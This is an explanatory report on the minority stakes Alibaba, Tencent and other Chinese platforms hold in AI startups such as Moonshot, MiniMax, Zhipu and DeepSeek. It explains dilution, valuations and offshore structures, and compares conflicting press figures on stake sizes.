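# Stakes held by Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese tech giants in AI startups

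## The platforms, the startups and how startup shares work

China's leading artificial intelligence models come from its large internet companies and from startups, most of which began in 2023, in the months after ChatGPT appeared. The large companies, commonly called platforms, have their own users and usually their own cloud or payment systems. They compete with the startups for the same customers, but since 2023 they have also bought minority stakes (less than half of a company's shares) in all of the best-known startups.

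### The platforms

Alibaba is an e-commerce company that also runs China's largest cloud computing business. Its models and chatbot are called Qwen (Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese), and many of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Tencent owns WeChat, the country's main messaging app, as well as a large games business and a cloud business. Its own model is called Hunyuan and its chatbot Yuanbao, which has also run on a startup's models since February 2025. ByteDance, which owns Douyin and created TikTok, rents out computing power through its Volcano Engine cloud and calls both its model and its chatbot Doubao. Baidu runs a search engine and a cloud business, and its model and chatbot are both called Ernie. Meituan is mainly a food delivery company. It trains models called LongCat but has no cloud business comparable to those of the other four.

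The platforms are far bigger than the startups they invest in. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI hardware over three years. *Two Giants Compete for Position in AI* (Liu and Guan, 2025) reports that this exceeded its total for the previous decade. The platforms also have larger audiences. *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (DoNews, 2026) cites figures from the data firm QuestMobile showing that Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek were the three AI apps with the most monthly users in China in March 2026. Of the three, only DeepSeek belongs to a startup.

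### The six tigers and DeepSeek

The press calls six of the startups the "AI tigers": Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI.

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, is the oldest of these startups. Caproasia reports that Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded it in 2019. It trains the GLM models and has focused on installing them on companies' and government bodies' own machines. On January 8, 2026, it listed in Hong Kong under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, and raised about HK$4.35 billion. Its law firm, Linklaters (2026), described this as the world's first stock market listing by a large-model developer.

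MiniMax followed a day later, and its shares more than doubled on their first day of trading, according to Huxiu's *两大AI“妖股”，杀回A 股* (2026). Yan Junjie, its founder and chief executive, set up the parent company in 2021. MiniMax makes models for text, speech and video, sells mostly to consumers and earns over 70% of its revenue abroad. Both companies have since sought a second listing on the STAR Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology companies. Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reported that Zhipu hoped to raise 15 billion yuan there.

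Yang Zhilin, an AI researcher who studied at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot in 2023. Its product is Kimi, a chatbot and the model behind it. The July 2026 version, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is the world's largest open-weight model, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing at the start of September 2026. A week later, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* that the company was also considering Shanghai.

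StepFun is a Shanghai company that Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice president, founded in 2023. It trains the Step models and puts them into phones and cars. It too was planning to list in Hong Kong. In late November 2026, the Communist Party's disciplinary body announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai, who had promoted the city's technology companies. StepFun then suspended its listing plans, according to Reuters reporting cited in Lianhe Zaobao's *陈吉宁落马后 阶跃星辰和无问芯穹据报暂停赴港上市* (2026).

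The remaining two tigers, Baichuan and 01.AI, had both given up competing in general-purpose models by June 2026, DoNews reported, and neither has listed. Wang Xiaochuan, who earlier built the search engine Sogou, founded Baichuan in 2023 and has since turned it toward medical AI. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded 01.AI the same year and released the Yi models.

DeepSeek is usually counted separately from the six, mainly because of its funding. Liang Wenfeng started it in 2023 out of High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund, and it took no outside investment for three years. It became famous in early 2025 with R1, a reasoning model released for free download, and launched its V4 models in 2026. DeepSeek has not listed either, though it has hired a securities firm to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding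 Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026).

### Why the startups took platform money

Training a large model is expensive, and startups must pay for chips and researchers long before they have much revenue. Even in 2025, Zhipu took in only 724 million yuan and MiniMax 543 million, according to Huxiu. StepFun took in just under 500 million, according to iFeng's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). Together, these three startups, among the most successful in the country, had revenue of less than 1.8 billion yuan, or around $250 million. Tencent's capital spending was 39 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2024 alone, Liu and Guan report, as it hurried to buy chips before American export rules tightened.

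Those export rules gave the platforms a second advantage. Since October 2022 the United States has barred Chinese companies from buying the most powerful Nvidia chips, so even a well-funded startup could run short of computing power. The platforms had data centers and stocks of chips, and they rented out both. Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, said that the company's cloud hosted half of China's generative AI companies, Gulf News reported in early 2024. Alibaba also paid for its shares in Zhipu and 01.AI partly in computing power, according to *Alibaba, Tencent’s Expansion Into AI Creates Opportunities* (Liu and Guan, 2025).

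Meanwhile, American venture capital, one of the usual alternatives, was shrinking. It had financed much of the previous generation of Chinese internet companies. In June 2023 Sequoia Capital, perhaps the best-known American venture firm, announced that it would split off its Chinese arm, which now operates as HongShan. Two months later President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025. HongShan kept investing, and it backed both Zhipu and Moonshot. The decline was mostly in the money that investors supplied to such firms, much of which had come from American pension funds and university endowments.

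It is hard to say how much of the gap this explains, since Chinese venture funds were also struggling for domestic reasons. American AI companies raised more than $380 billion in venture funding between 2023 and 2026 and Chinese startups barely a tenth of that, according to Boston Consulting Group figures quoted in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026). Yap runs the Asian business of a financing company, so he has a commercial interest in the shortage. But his point that China's state investment funds tend to prefer later-stage startups fits the early rounds well, since most of the tigers were a few months old in 2023.

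DeepSeek does not fit this account neatly. Backed by a hedge fund and using a modest stock of chips, it trained models good enough that Tencent put them into Yuanbao and paused some of the training of its own Hunyuan. Its success undercut the belief that only companies with enormous resources could build a foundation model. But DeepSeek eventually sought outside investors too. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) reports that it closed its first outside round in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself and Tencent about 10 billion. One reported motive was to keep researchers whom rivals were trying to hire. A startup could therefore reach the frontier without platform money if it had another backer, but staying there was harder.

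### Preferred shares, valuation and dilution

A startup's founders and employees usually hold ordinary shares. Its investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights, such as a veto over certain decisions or a claim to be repaid first if the company is sold or closes.

Suppose an investor pays $100 million for preferred shares amounting to 20% of a startup, with the right to get that $100 million back before anyone else receives anything. If a buyer takes over the company for $200 million, a 20% share would be only $40 million, so the investor uses the preference and takes $100 million. If the price is $1 billion, the investor does better by converting to ordinary shares and taking 20%, or $200 million. Preferred shares normally convert to ordinary shares when a company lists. Just before MiniMax went public, preferred shares made up about three-fifths of its shares.

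Investors negotiate their exact rights with the startup and do not always get more than the founder. In DeepSeek's first round, the commercial investors accepted non-voting shares and agreed not to sell for five years, while a state-backed fund received voting rights, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026).

The price of a funding round implies a value for the whole company. The pre-money valuation is the value the two sides agree on before the new investment, and the post-money valuation adds the investment to it. In the example above, $100 million bought 20%, so the post-money valuation is $500 million and the pre-money valuation is $400 million. News reports often don't specify which valuation they are using, and the difference can be large. DeepSeek's second round, in the autumn of 2026, gave it a post-money valuation of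 about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. If the round raised 105.5 billion yuan, as reported earlier, the pre-money valuation was 510 billion. Post-money valuations also tend to overstate a startup's value, because they price every share like the newest preferred shares, even ordinary shares that lack the same protection.

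When a company issues new shares, everyone who does not buy any ends up with a smaller percentage. This is dilution, and the rule is:

new percentage = old percentage × (1 − the new investors' share)

Suppose a platform held 10% of the startup before the $100 million round. The new investors get 20%, so the platform now has 10% × (1 − 0.20) = 8%. It has lost no money on paper, since 10% of $400 million and 8% of $500 million are both $40 million. To stay at 10%, it would have had to buy a tenth of the new shares for $10 million. After two more rounds that each gave new investors 20%, its stake would fall to 6.4% and then to about 5.1%. Tigers that raised money every few months diluted their early backers this way, so accurate reports from different dates can give different figures for the same platform's stake.

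### Look-through stakes

Investors often hold startup shares through an intermediate vehicle, such as a partnership set up for a single funding round. An investor's look-through stake is its share of the vehicle multiplied by the vehicle's share of the startup. If a platform owns 30% of a partnership and the partnership owns 20% of a startup, the platform's look-through stake is 30% × 20% = 6%.

In DeepSeek's second round, investors put their money into a Hangzhou partnership that holds 17.3% of the company, and Tencent affiliates supplied about 9.6% of that money, Yicai Global reports. If the partnership divides its holding in proportion to what each investor paid, Tencent gained an indirect stake of roughly 1.7%, on top of whatever it kept from the first round. That figure is Tencent's share of the value, and its voting power can differ because whoever manages a partnership usually decides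 how to vote all of its shares.

### Offshore structures and VIEs

Many Chinese startups have sold shares in a foreign parent company instead of in the Chinese business. In a typical offshore structure, the founders and investors own a company in the Cayman Islands. That company owns one in Hong Kong, which owns a subsidiary in mainland China. Foreign funds are familiar with this arrangement, and it makes a listing outside the mainland easier. MiniMax, for example, has a Cayman parent.

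Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of many internet services, however, so the foreign-owned mainland subsidiary often cannot own the company that holds the necessary licenses. Lawyers get around this with a variable interest entity, or VIE. Chinese citizens, usually the founders, remain the registered owners of the licensed company. They and the company sign contracts that give the subsidiary the company's profits, the owners' votes and an option to buy their shares if the law ever allows it. The Cayman parent can then report the licensed company's results as its own, although it owns none of the shares. An investor in the parent depends on those contracts, and it is uncertain how far a Chinese court would enforce them. Alibaba and Tencent also used VIEs as they grew.

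Some startups have recently given up their offshore structures. StepFun dismantled its structure in April 2026 so that the mainland company could apply directly for a Hong Kong listing, iFeng reported. Moonshot also unwound its overseas holding company before it filed, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. In such a move, existing investors exchange their shares in the foreign parent for shares in the Chinese company. Zhipu listed as a mainland company from the start.

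### Who has invested in whom

Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in four of the six tigers: Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and Baichuan. Alibaba also backed 01.AI, and Tencent backed StepFun and DeepSeek. Meituan has invested in Zhipu and Moonshot and joined DeepSeek's second round. ByteDance and Baidu do not appear on any of the startups' published investor lists and have relied on their own models.

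Other large technology companies hold shares too. Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, invested in Zhipu, and the phone maker Xiaomi invested in Zhipu and MiniMax. In the table, "yes" means that the platform or its investment arm has invested at some point, even if it has since sold shares. "No" means that no such investment appears in the published lists, though a small or undisclosed one may exist.

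| Startup | Alibaba | Tencent | Meituan | ByteDance | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MiniMax | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Moonshot | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Baichuan | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| StepFun | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 01.AI | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

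## Alibaba's stakes and its own Qwen models

Alibaba invested in five of the six AI tigers between September 2023 and March 2024. It later bought more shares in at least two of them, Moonshot and MiniMax. By the summer of 2026, its holdings in Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu were worth $10 billion to $12 billion on paper. Alibaba also trains and sells Qwen, which competes with the models of all three.

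### The five stakes

Alibaba bought into Zhipu in September 2023 and Baichuan in October. It then led rounds at 01.AI in November, Moonshot in February 2024 and MiniMax in March. This account comes from Wallstreetcn's *76亿押注长鑫，阿里投资之变*, which first appeared on the technology news site of Tencent, Alibaba's rival and frequent co-investor.

Most of the values come from Yicai's *阿里AI投资全纪录* (2026), a July review of Alibaba's AI investments. The article is admiring and lists "advertising" among its keywords, so its numbers should be read with some caution. Yicai valued the two listed companies at their early July share prices and Moonshot at a valuation then circulating among investors.

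| Startup | First investment | Amount invested | Share of the company | Value in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | February 2024 or earlier | About $0.8 billion by March 2024, over 8 billion yuan by July 2026 | About 36% in March 2024, probably 20–26% in August 2026 | $5–7 billion |
| MiniMax | March 2024 | 2.9 billion yuan | 13.66% before its listing | About 21 billion yuan ($3 billion) |
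| Zhipu | September 2023 | 0.2 or 1.2 billion yuan | Roughly 3% | About 14 billion yuan ($2 billion) |
| Baichuan | October 2023 | No figure | No figure | No market price |
| 01.AI | November 2023 | No figure | No figure | No market price |

The sources disagree about what Alibaba paid for its stake in Zhipu. According to Wallstreetcn, Alibaba's cloud business put 1.2 billion yuan into Zhipu's Series B round, and its affiliate Ant Group added 440 million. Yicai reports that Alibaba has gained about 14 billion yuan on Zhipu, or roughly 70 times its investment, which would mean it paid only about 200 million. If it paid 1.2 billion, the gain would be about 12 times its investment. Alibaba may have sold some of its shares, or one of the figures may be wrong. In either case, the holding is worth about the same, roughly 3% of Zhipu's stock market value in early September, which was $66 billion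 according to China Money Network. That percentage is approximate because Yicai's figure is two months older.

MiniMax's prospectus, as cited by Wallstreetcn, put Alibaba's indirect holding at 13.66%. The listing then diluted that stake, and Alibaba bought more shares in 2026, so the current figure may be slightly different. Wallstreetcn also reports that Alibaba led MiniMax's March 2024 round with at least $600 million, but Yicai puts Alibaba's 2024 and 2026 purchases combined at only 2.9 billion yuan (around $400 million). The $600 million figure is probably the size of the whole round, which the press often attributes to the lead investor.

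Baichuan and 01.AI have no recent valuations, and Yicai leaves both out of its account of Alibaba's successes. Any losses on them would lower the average return on Alibaba's investments in the tigers, but probably not by much, because the gains on the other three have been so large.

### How much of Moonshot Alibaba owns

Alibaba disclosed in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* that it had invested about $0.8 billion in Moonshot during the year to March 31, 2024, for preferred shares amounting to about 36% of the company. At that average price, all of Moonshot was worth about $2.2 billion. Moonshot was the only company on that year's list of significant investments.

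Journalists still use the 36% figure, though it is badly out of date. Wallstreetcn repeated it in July 2026, after several more funding rounds had diluted the stake.

A much lower figure appeared a few weeks later. Sina's *据报月之暗面与阿里达成2万张英伟达芯片协议 阿里巴巴-W早盘涨超7%* (2026) reported on August 3 that Alibaba had invested a total of $800 million in Moonshot and that its shares were worth about $5 billion. That implies a stake of about 15% at the $33 billion valuation the article gives for Moonshot, or about 14% at the $35 billion it gives elsewhere.

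Sina's $800 million total looks too low. Alibaba had already spent about that much by March 2024, and according to the same article, it invested in every round after its first. Yicai counts seven investments between 2023 and 2026, totaling more than 8 billion yuan (at least $1.1 billion). Sina's total appears to be the 2024 amount without the later purchases. The article does not explain where its $5 billion figure comes from, so that figure may have a similar problem.

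The dilution formula from the previous section offers a check. By early August, Moonshot had closed its Series F round, raising more than $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion. It therefore sold about a tenth of the company. Between March 2024 and that point, press reports describe at least five rounds: a Series B in August 2024, a Series C and a C+, a round in May 2026 and the Series F. If each of them sold a tenth of the company and Alibaba bought nothing, its stake would have fallen as follows:

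after five rounds: 36% × 0.9⁵ = 21.3%

after six rounds: 36% × 0.9⁶ = 19.1%

However, Alibaba kept buying, and spent at least $300 million more after March 2024 if Yicai's total is right. How much that added to its stake depends on when it paid. At a valuation of $4 billion, $300 million buys 7.5% of the company, and four later rounds of the same size would reduce that to about 5%. At a valuation of $20 billion, it buys only 1.5%. Adding these percentages to the figures above gives a stake of between 20% and 26%.

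Yicai's estimate of the gain supports the same conclusion. It reports that Alibaba's shares in Moonshot were worth more than six times what Alibaba had paid, which comes to at least 48 billion yuan, or about $7 billion. That is 20% of Moonshot at a valuation of $35 billion, or a higher percentage if Yicai used a lower valuation.

A stake in the low or middle twenties therefore seems more likely than 15%. Dilution from rounds of this size would have reduced Alibaba's stake to 15% only after eight rounds in which it bought no shares. The stake could also have fallen that far if Moonshot sold more than a tenth of itself in some rounds or set aside a large block of shares for employees, or if Alibaba sold some of its own shares.

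Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) does not show whether the company still held its Moonshot shares on March 31, 2026. It lists Ant Group as Alibaba's only significant investment on that date, but Hong Kong's listing rules apply that label only to investments worth at least 5% of a company's total assets. For Alibaba, that threshold was about 95 billion yuan, or $14 billion. Even a 36% stake in a $35 billion company would be worth less than that.

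Moonshot's September listing application does not settle the question either, because it is confidential. Hong Kong requires companies to publish a prospectus before listing, and Moonshot's would have to disclose the main shareholders and their percentage stakes.

Sina's *月之暗面增资 增幅达417.09%* (2026) reported later that month that Moonshot's registered capital in China had also risen, from 2.24 million to 11.58 million yuan. Registered capital is the sum that shareholders have formally committed to a Chinese company, and it can be tiny compared with what investors paid for their shares. The fivefold rise more likely came from investors in the former offshore parent taking up their shares in the Chinese company. It does not mean that Moonshot diluted its old investors to a fifth of what they had.

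All of these estimates are of Alibaba's stake as it stood in August. By early September Moonshot was raising money again at a valuation of $50 billion, and it hoped to sell another $3 billion of shares in its listing. Both share sales would reduce Alibaba's percentage further unless it bought a proportional amount of the new shares.

### Why Alibaba funds Qwen's rivals

Alibaba owns shares in these startups, rents them computing power and sells models that compete with theirs. It owns all of Qwen but only perhaps a fifth of Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. As a shareholder, Alibaba gains when a customer chooses Kimi, but it would usually gain more from selling that customer Qwen. As long as advanced chips are scarce, computing power that Alibaba rents to Moonshot is also unavailable for training or running Qwen.

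Alibaba wrote in the annual report that it would keep investing in its own models to maintain technological leadership. In their May 2026 letter to shareholders, Joseph Tsai and the chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company had updated the Qwen models three times in three months. The newest, Qwen3.7-Max, was designed for AI agents.

Alibaba still backs these rivals partly to win customers for its cloud business. In an earlier shareholder letter, according to Wallstreetcn, Tsai and Wu said Alibaba wanted to supply the computing power that the boom in large models would require. Startups that train such models are among the heaviest users of computing, and Alibaba paid for part of its shares in them with computing on its own cloud. Yicai, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot spent more than $200 million on Alibaba Cloud in the first half of 2026. MiniMax bought about $58 million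 of computing from all its suppliers in the first nine months of 2025, and Alibaba Cloud was the largest of them.

At the rate of early 2026, Moonshot's spending would account for a little under 2% of Alibaba's cloud revenue, which was $22.9 billion in the year to March 2026. Moonshot's own recurring revenue in April was just over $200 million a year, according to a partner at Meituan's investment fund quoted by EqualOcean. In half a year, it paid Alibaba Cloud about twice what its customers would pay it over the same period at that rate. Investors, including Alibaba, covered the difference. Such sales are real, but less secure than sales to a company that can pay out of its own revenue.

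The cloud business can also earn money when the startups find customers. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax all offer their models alongside Qwen on Bailian, Alibaba Cloud's service for renting AI models. A business that prefers Moonshot's Kimi can stay with Alibaba Cloud, and Alibaba still earns something from the sale. A wider choice of models may help Alibaba catch up with ByteDance, whose Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of the use of large models on Chinese public clouds in 2025, against 27% for Alibaba, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by Wallstreetcn. But Alibaba does not need to own shares in the startups to offer their models. Moonshot releases the weights of its main models, and cloud companies can make agreements to host models without investing in their developers.

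The stakes may also serve as a hedge in case Qwen falls behind. In 2023 nobody knew which Chinese developer would build the best model, and buying shares in most of the candidates improved Alibaba's chances of owning part of the winner. Chinese investors joked that it was collecting stamps. The hedge works only if Alibaba owns shares in the company that pulls ahead. It had none in DeepSeek when R1 overtook the other Chinese models in early 2025, and it denied rumors that it was about to buy 10%. It also owns no part of ByteDance's Doubao.

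Even where Alibaba owns shares in a startup, they offset only part of the risk to Qwen. If Moonshot's Kimi took business from Qwen, making Alibaba's model business $1 billion less valuable and Moonshot $1 billion more valuable, a 20% stake in Moonshot would gain only $200 million in value. The shares are a better hedge if the startup takes business mainly from other companies or enlarges the whole market. They also work better if Alibaba can sell them, which is difficult before a listing.

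The third reason is financial return. According to Yicai, Alibaba had gained about 40 billion yuan on Moonshot, 18 billion on MiniMax and 14 billion on Zhipu by July 2026. That comes to 72 billion yuan, or more than $10 billion, on an outlay of 11 to 12 billion yuan. Yicai put the gain on all of Alibaba's AI investments over three years at more than 210 billion yuan. More than half of that came from CXMT, a memory chip maker that was about to list in Shanghai, and about a third came from the model startups.

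Gains like these have become important to Alibaba's reported profits. Its operating income fell from 141 billion yuan to 50 billion in the year to March 2026, partly because of heavy spending on fast delivery and AI. In the same year it recorded gains of 74 billion yuan from selling and revaluing investments across its whole portfolio, not only AI. These gains include "deemed disposals", where the dilution of a stake is treated as a partial sale. A startup that raises money at a higher price can therefore add to Alibaba's reported profit even though Alibaba has sold nothing and received no cash.

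The gains are mostly on paper, and some could shrink quickly. MiniMax's shares fell for several days when the first large group of early investors became free to sell, Wallstreetcn reports. Alibaba probably did not plan for returns on this scale. In 2023 it was unclear how any of these companies would make money, and several of the people who explained the strategy to journalists in 2026 spoke after the stakes had risen in value.

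### Investing without control

Alibaba invested differently in the 2010s, when it often started with a minority stake and then bought the whole company, as it did with the food delivery service Ele.me. It also expected the companies it backed to avoid Tencent. In 2014 it asked Meituan, in which it held about 7%, to drop Tencent's payment service and accept only Alipay, which was run by Alibaba's affiliate. Meituan's founder, Wang Xing, refused, and Alibaba sold most or all of its shares over the next two years for around $900 million.

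Alibaba has made no such demand of the AI startups. Tencent invested in Moonshot half a year after Alibaba became its largest institutional shareholder, and the two then took part in further rounds together. Wallstreetcn and Yicai both describe this as Alibaba's new philosophy of preferring cooperation to control. An investor told Tencent's reporters that good startups are scarce and the platforms no longer have the power to make them choose. This simpler explanation seems more convincing, because Moonshot could have gone to other investors in early 2024, and a startup that needs computing power has good reason to avoid depending on one cloud company.

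Alibaba has not ruled out taking control in the future. Its 2026 annual report describes a staged approach that may begin with a minority stake and some business cooperation. If the relationship goes well, Alibaba "may increase our investment or acquire the investee company completely". The passage covers its investments in general and does not mention Moonshot. Buying a startup worth tens of billions of dollars would be far harder than buying Ele.me was.

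### Kimi K3 and Qwen

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, about two months after Alibaba had presented Qwen3.7-Max to its shareholders as its latest model. Kimi K3 was better than Alibaba's own model by several measures, a situation in which Alibaba's stake in Moonshot could serve as a hedge.

*Kimi K3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that K3 scored 1543 on AA-Briefcase, a test in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office work from large collections of files. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored higher, at 1574. Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, had scored 816. *Kimi K3实测* (老编聊科技, 2026) reports that K3 also placed first on Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models by how well they build web pages. K3 therefore ranked above any Qwen model on either list. The rankings alone do not show how far behind Qwen was, and K3's improvement over K2.6 suggests that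 the lead could change quickly.

Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost more to run on these tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour for each. One of Alibaba's goals for Qwen is to make it cheaper to run. A customer with many simple requests might therefore prefer a weaker Qwen model, while one with a few difficult tasks might choose K3. If customers divide this way, Moonshot's success hurts Alibaba less than one would expect from the rankings.

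Demand for K3 soon strained Moonshot's supply of computing power. This put Alibaba's interests in conflict, because it could have kept its scarce chips for Qwen and left a rival short. Instead, it agreed to let Moonshot use a large cluster of Nvidia chips, Sina reported on August 3, citing Bloomberg. At least in this case, Alibaba's interests as a cloud supplier and shareholder outweighed its interest in holding back a competitor. It is unclear whether Moonshot got all the computing power it wanted, or how Alibaba would have acted if Qwen had urgently needed the same chips.

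Alibaba's shares rose about 6% that morning, adding roughly $17 billion to its market value. That is more than three times Sina's estimate of the value of Alibaba's Moonshot stake, so the stake alone cannot explain the whole rise. Investors may have taken the agreement as a sign of strong demand for Alibaba's cloud. Other news may also have moved the price, and one morning's trading is weak evidence about Alibaba's strategy.

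The hedge also paid off in part. Moonshot's valuation rose from $35 billion in the Series F round to $50 billion in the round under way in September. Alibaba's 20% stake gained at most $3 billion on paper, and less if the higher valuation includes the new investors' money. That gain is small compared with Alibaba's three-year, $53 billion plan for cloud and AI hardware, and it could not make up for a lasting failure of Qwen.

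K3 also made Moonshot less dependent on Alibaba for customers. By September, Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host Kimi on their clouds in return for a share of the revenue. Alibaba would benefit from such deals as a shareholder, but the computing sales would go to its competitors.

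## Tencent's minority stakes

Tencent's stakes in the five AI tigers it has backed appear to be small. It has spent far more on DeepSeek, investing about 10 billion yuan in June 2026 and about the same amount that autumn. Together, the two investments are more than Alibaba had spent on Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined by July.

### Small stakes in five tigers

Tencent's stake in MiniMax is the easiest to measure. TechNode reported that Tencent invested $40 million in the company in June 2023 at a valuation of more than $1.2 billion. At that valuation, the investment bought at most 3.3% of MiniMax. Alibaba's stake just before MiniMax listed was about four times as large.

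What Tencent paid for its other stakes is unknown, because startups usually announce only the total for a round.

| Startup | Tencent's first known investment | Amount | Tencent's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | June 2023 | $40 million from Tencent | At most 3.3% when it invested |
| Zhipu | 2023 | Over 2.5 billion yuan from all investors that year | No figure |
| Baichuan | October 2023 | $300 million from all investors | No figure |
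| Moonshot | August 2024 (Series B) | Just over $300 million from all investors | Under 10% when it invested |
| StepFun | December 2024 (Series B) | Several hundred million dollars from all investors | No figure |

Tencent bought less than roughly 9% of Moonshot in the round, since that was the total stake sold to all investors, at a valuation of about $3.3 billion. No reliable percentage is public for Baichuan or StepFun, or for Moonshot today. More than ten investors contributed to Zhipu's 2023 total, so Tencent's part is unlikely to have been large. Zhipu and MiniMax now trade in Hong Kong, where shareholders must report their holdings only from 5% upward, so Tencent could have sold its MiniMax shares without announcing it.

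Tencent usually joined these rounds without leading them. Alibaba led rounds at MiniMax and Moonshot, and Shanghai state funds were the main investors in StepFun's Series B. In the same week as the MiniMax deal, Tencent also backed DeepLang AI, a model developer worth only $100 million. Tencent's other holdings include the chip designer Enflame and Infinigence, which helps customers get more out of scarce chips, according to Liu and Guan.

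Tencent does not seem to have asked for much in return from the AI startups it backs. Several work closely with Alibaba Cloud, which Tencent would have opposed if it wanted exclusive partners. However, the investment contracts are private and may contain conditions.

### Earlier investments in games and shopping

Tencent had invested in a similar way for more than a decade. In games, it sometimes bought whole companies, such as Riot Games, the American studio behind *League of Legends*, but it also took about 40% of Epic Games in 2012 and smaller stakes in many other studios. It generally left the founders in charge, even at Riot. Game studios and AI startups both depend on a few talented people who might leave if a new owner interfered.

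Tencent largely stopped competing in online shopping and backed other companies instead. In 2014 it bought 15% of JD.com, Alibaba's main rival, for about $215 million in cash and several of its own shopping sites. It also gave JD a prominent place in WeChat. Tencent became a large shareholder in Meituan, another Alibaba competitor, after backing Dianping, a restaurant review site that merged with Meituan in 2015. These stakes gave Tencent a position in markets where its own services had done poorly.

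Tencent later gave up most of its stakes in JD and Meituan. In December 2021 it announced that it would distribute about $16 billion of JD shares to its own shareholders, reducing its stake from about 17% to 2.3%. It did the same with about $20 billion of Meituan shares a year later. Tencent said JD could now finance its own growth. Chinese regulators were also punishing large platforms for anticompetitive conduct, which gave Tencent another reason to own less of its partners. JD kept its place in WeChat under an agreement the companies renewed in 2022, so the business relationship did not depend on a large shareholding.

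### Hunyuan and outside models

Tencent handed its shopping sites to JD, but it has kept developing its own AI models. The technology commentator 卫夕指北 (2026) writes in *小微日活3000万* that Tencent rebuilt the infrastructure for its Hunyuan models in February 2026 and then released a major version about every two months. The latest, Hy4, came out in November. According to Tencent's third-quarter results, it ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, which compares models on real tasks. This is only one ranking, and Tencent chose it, but it suggests that Hunyuan had improved a great deal.

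Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026) for the second quarter implies that new AI products, including Hunyuan, reduced its adjusted operating profit by 10.5 billion yuan, slightly more than Tencent paid for its first DeepSeek shares in the same quarter. The reduction grew to 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter. Tencent was clearly investing in DeepSeek alongside its own research, not as a cheap replacement for it.

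Tencent also readily uses other companies' models. Daily users of its Yuanbao chatbot rose about twentyfold within a month of the company adding DeepSeek's models in February 2025, Liu and Guan report. WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work that Tencent launched in March 2026, also offers models from several developers. On the August earnings call, managers described it as a coordinator that chooses a model for each task by weighing quality against cost, according to Wallstreetcn. Tencent's own Hunyuan is one of the options, and managers said it could become the main one if it performed best.

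Tencent is more cautious inside WeChat. It is testing an assistant there called Xiaowei, which runs on WeLM, a separate Tencent model designed to protect users' privacy and be cheap to run. An outside developer can therefore reach Tencent's office customers without getting the same access to WeChat, Tencent's most important app.

### Why Tencent invested in DeepSeek

In April 2026, Tencent and Alibaba were both discussing an investment in DeepSeek at a valuation above $20 billion, according to The Information (2026). The round closed in June at a valuation of between $52 billion and $59 billion, without Alibaba. In *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, Dina (2026) still described Tencent as "weighing" a 10 billion yuan investment. Later reports treat the money as invested.

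Tencent invested another 10 billion yuan in the autumn, according to iFeng, citing figures from The Information. Yicai Global's figure for Tencent's share of the round works out to almost the same amount.

On earnings calls, Tencent's executives have explained the company's use of outside models better than its purchase of DeepSeek shares. On November 18 Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said that WorkBuddy had become the largest customer of almost all of China's open-weight models. He put WorkBuddy's annualized gross revenue at more than $500 million, based on the previous seven days. According to the third-quarter results, WorkBuddy has more than 10 million daily users, who together use over 100 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write).

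Tencent therefore has a practical reason to want DeepSeek to stay in business and keep releasing good models. As a shareholder, it also gets back a little of the profit on anything it pays DeepSeek. That benefit is hard to estimate because Tencent can run open-weight models on its own computers and, as 卫夕指北 points out, has not disclosed how much of WorkBuddy's usage it handles this way and how much it buys from the developers.

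In June, outside commentator 象先志 (2026) gave a simpler explanation in *宁德时代为何挤进了DeepSeek的大名单*: Hunyuan had fallen behind Doubao and DeepSeek, and Tencent had more than a billion users but no model strong enough to serve them. This fits the first investment better than the second, which came only days before the full release of Hy4. Tencent had also been using DeepSeek's models for more than a year without owning any shares, so Hunyuan's weakness explains why it wanted the models but not fully why it wanted a stake.

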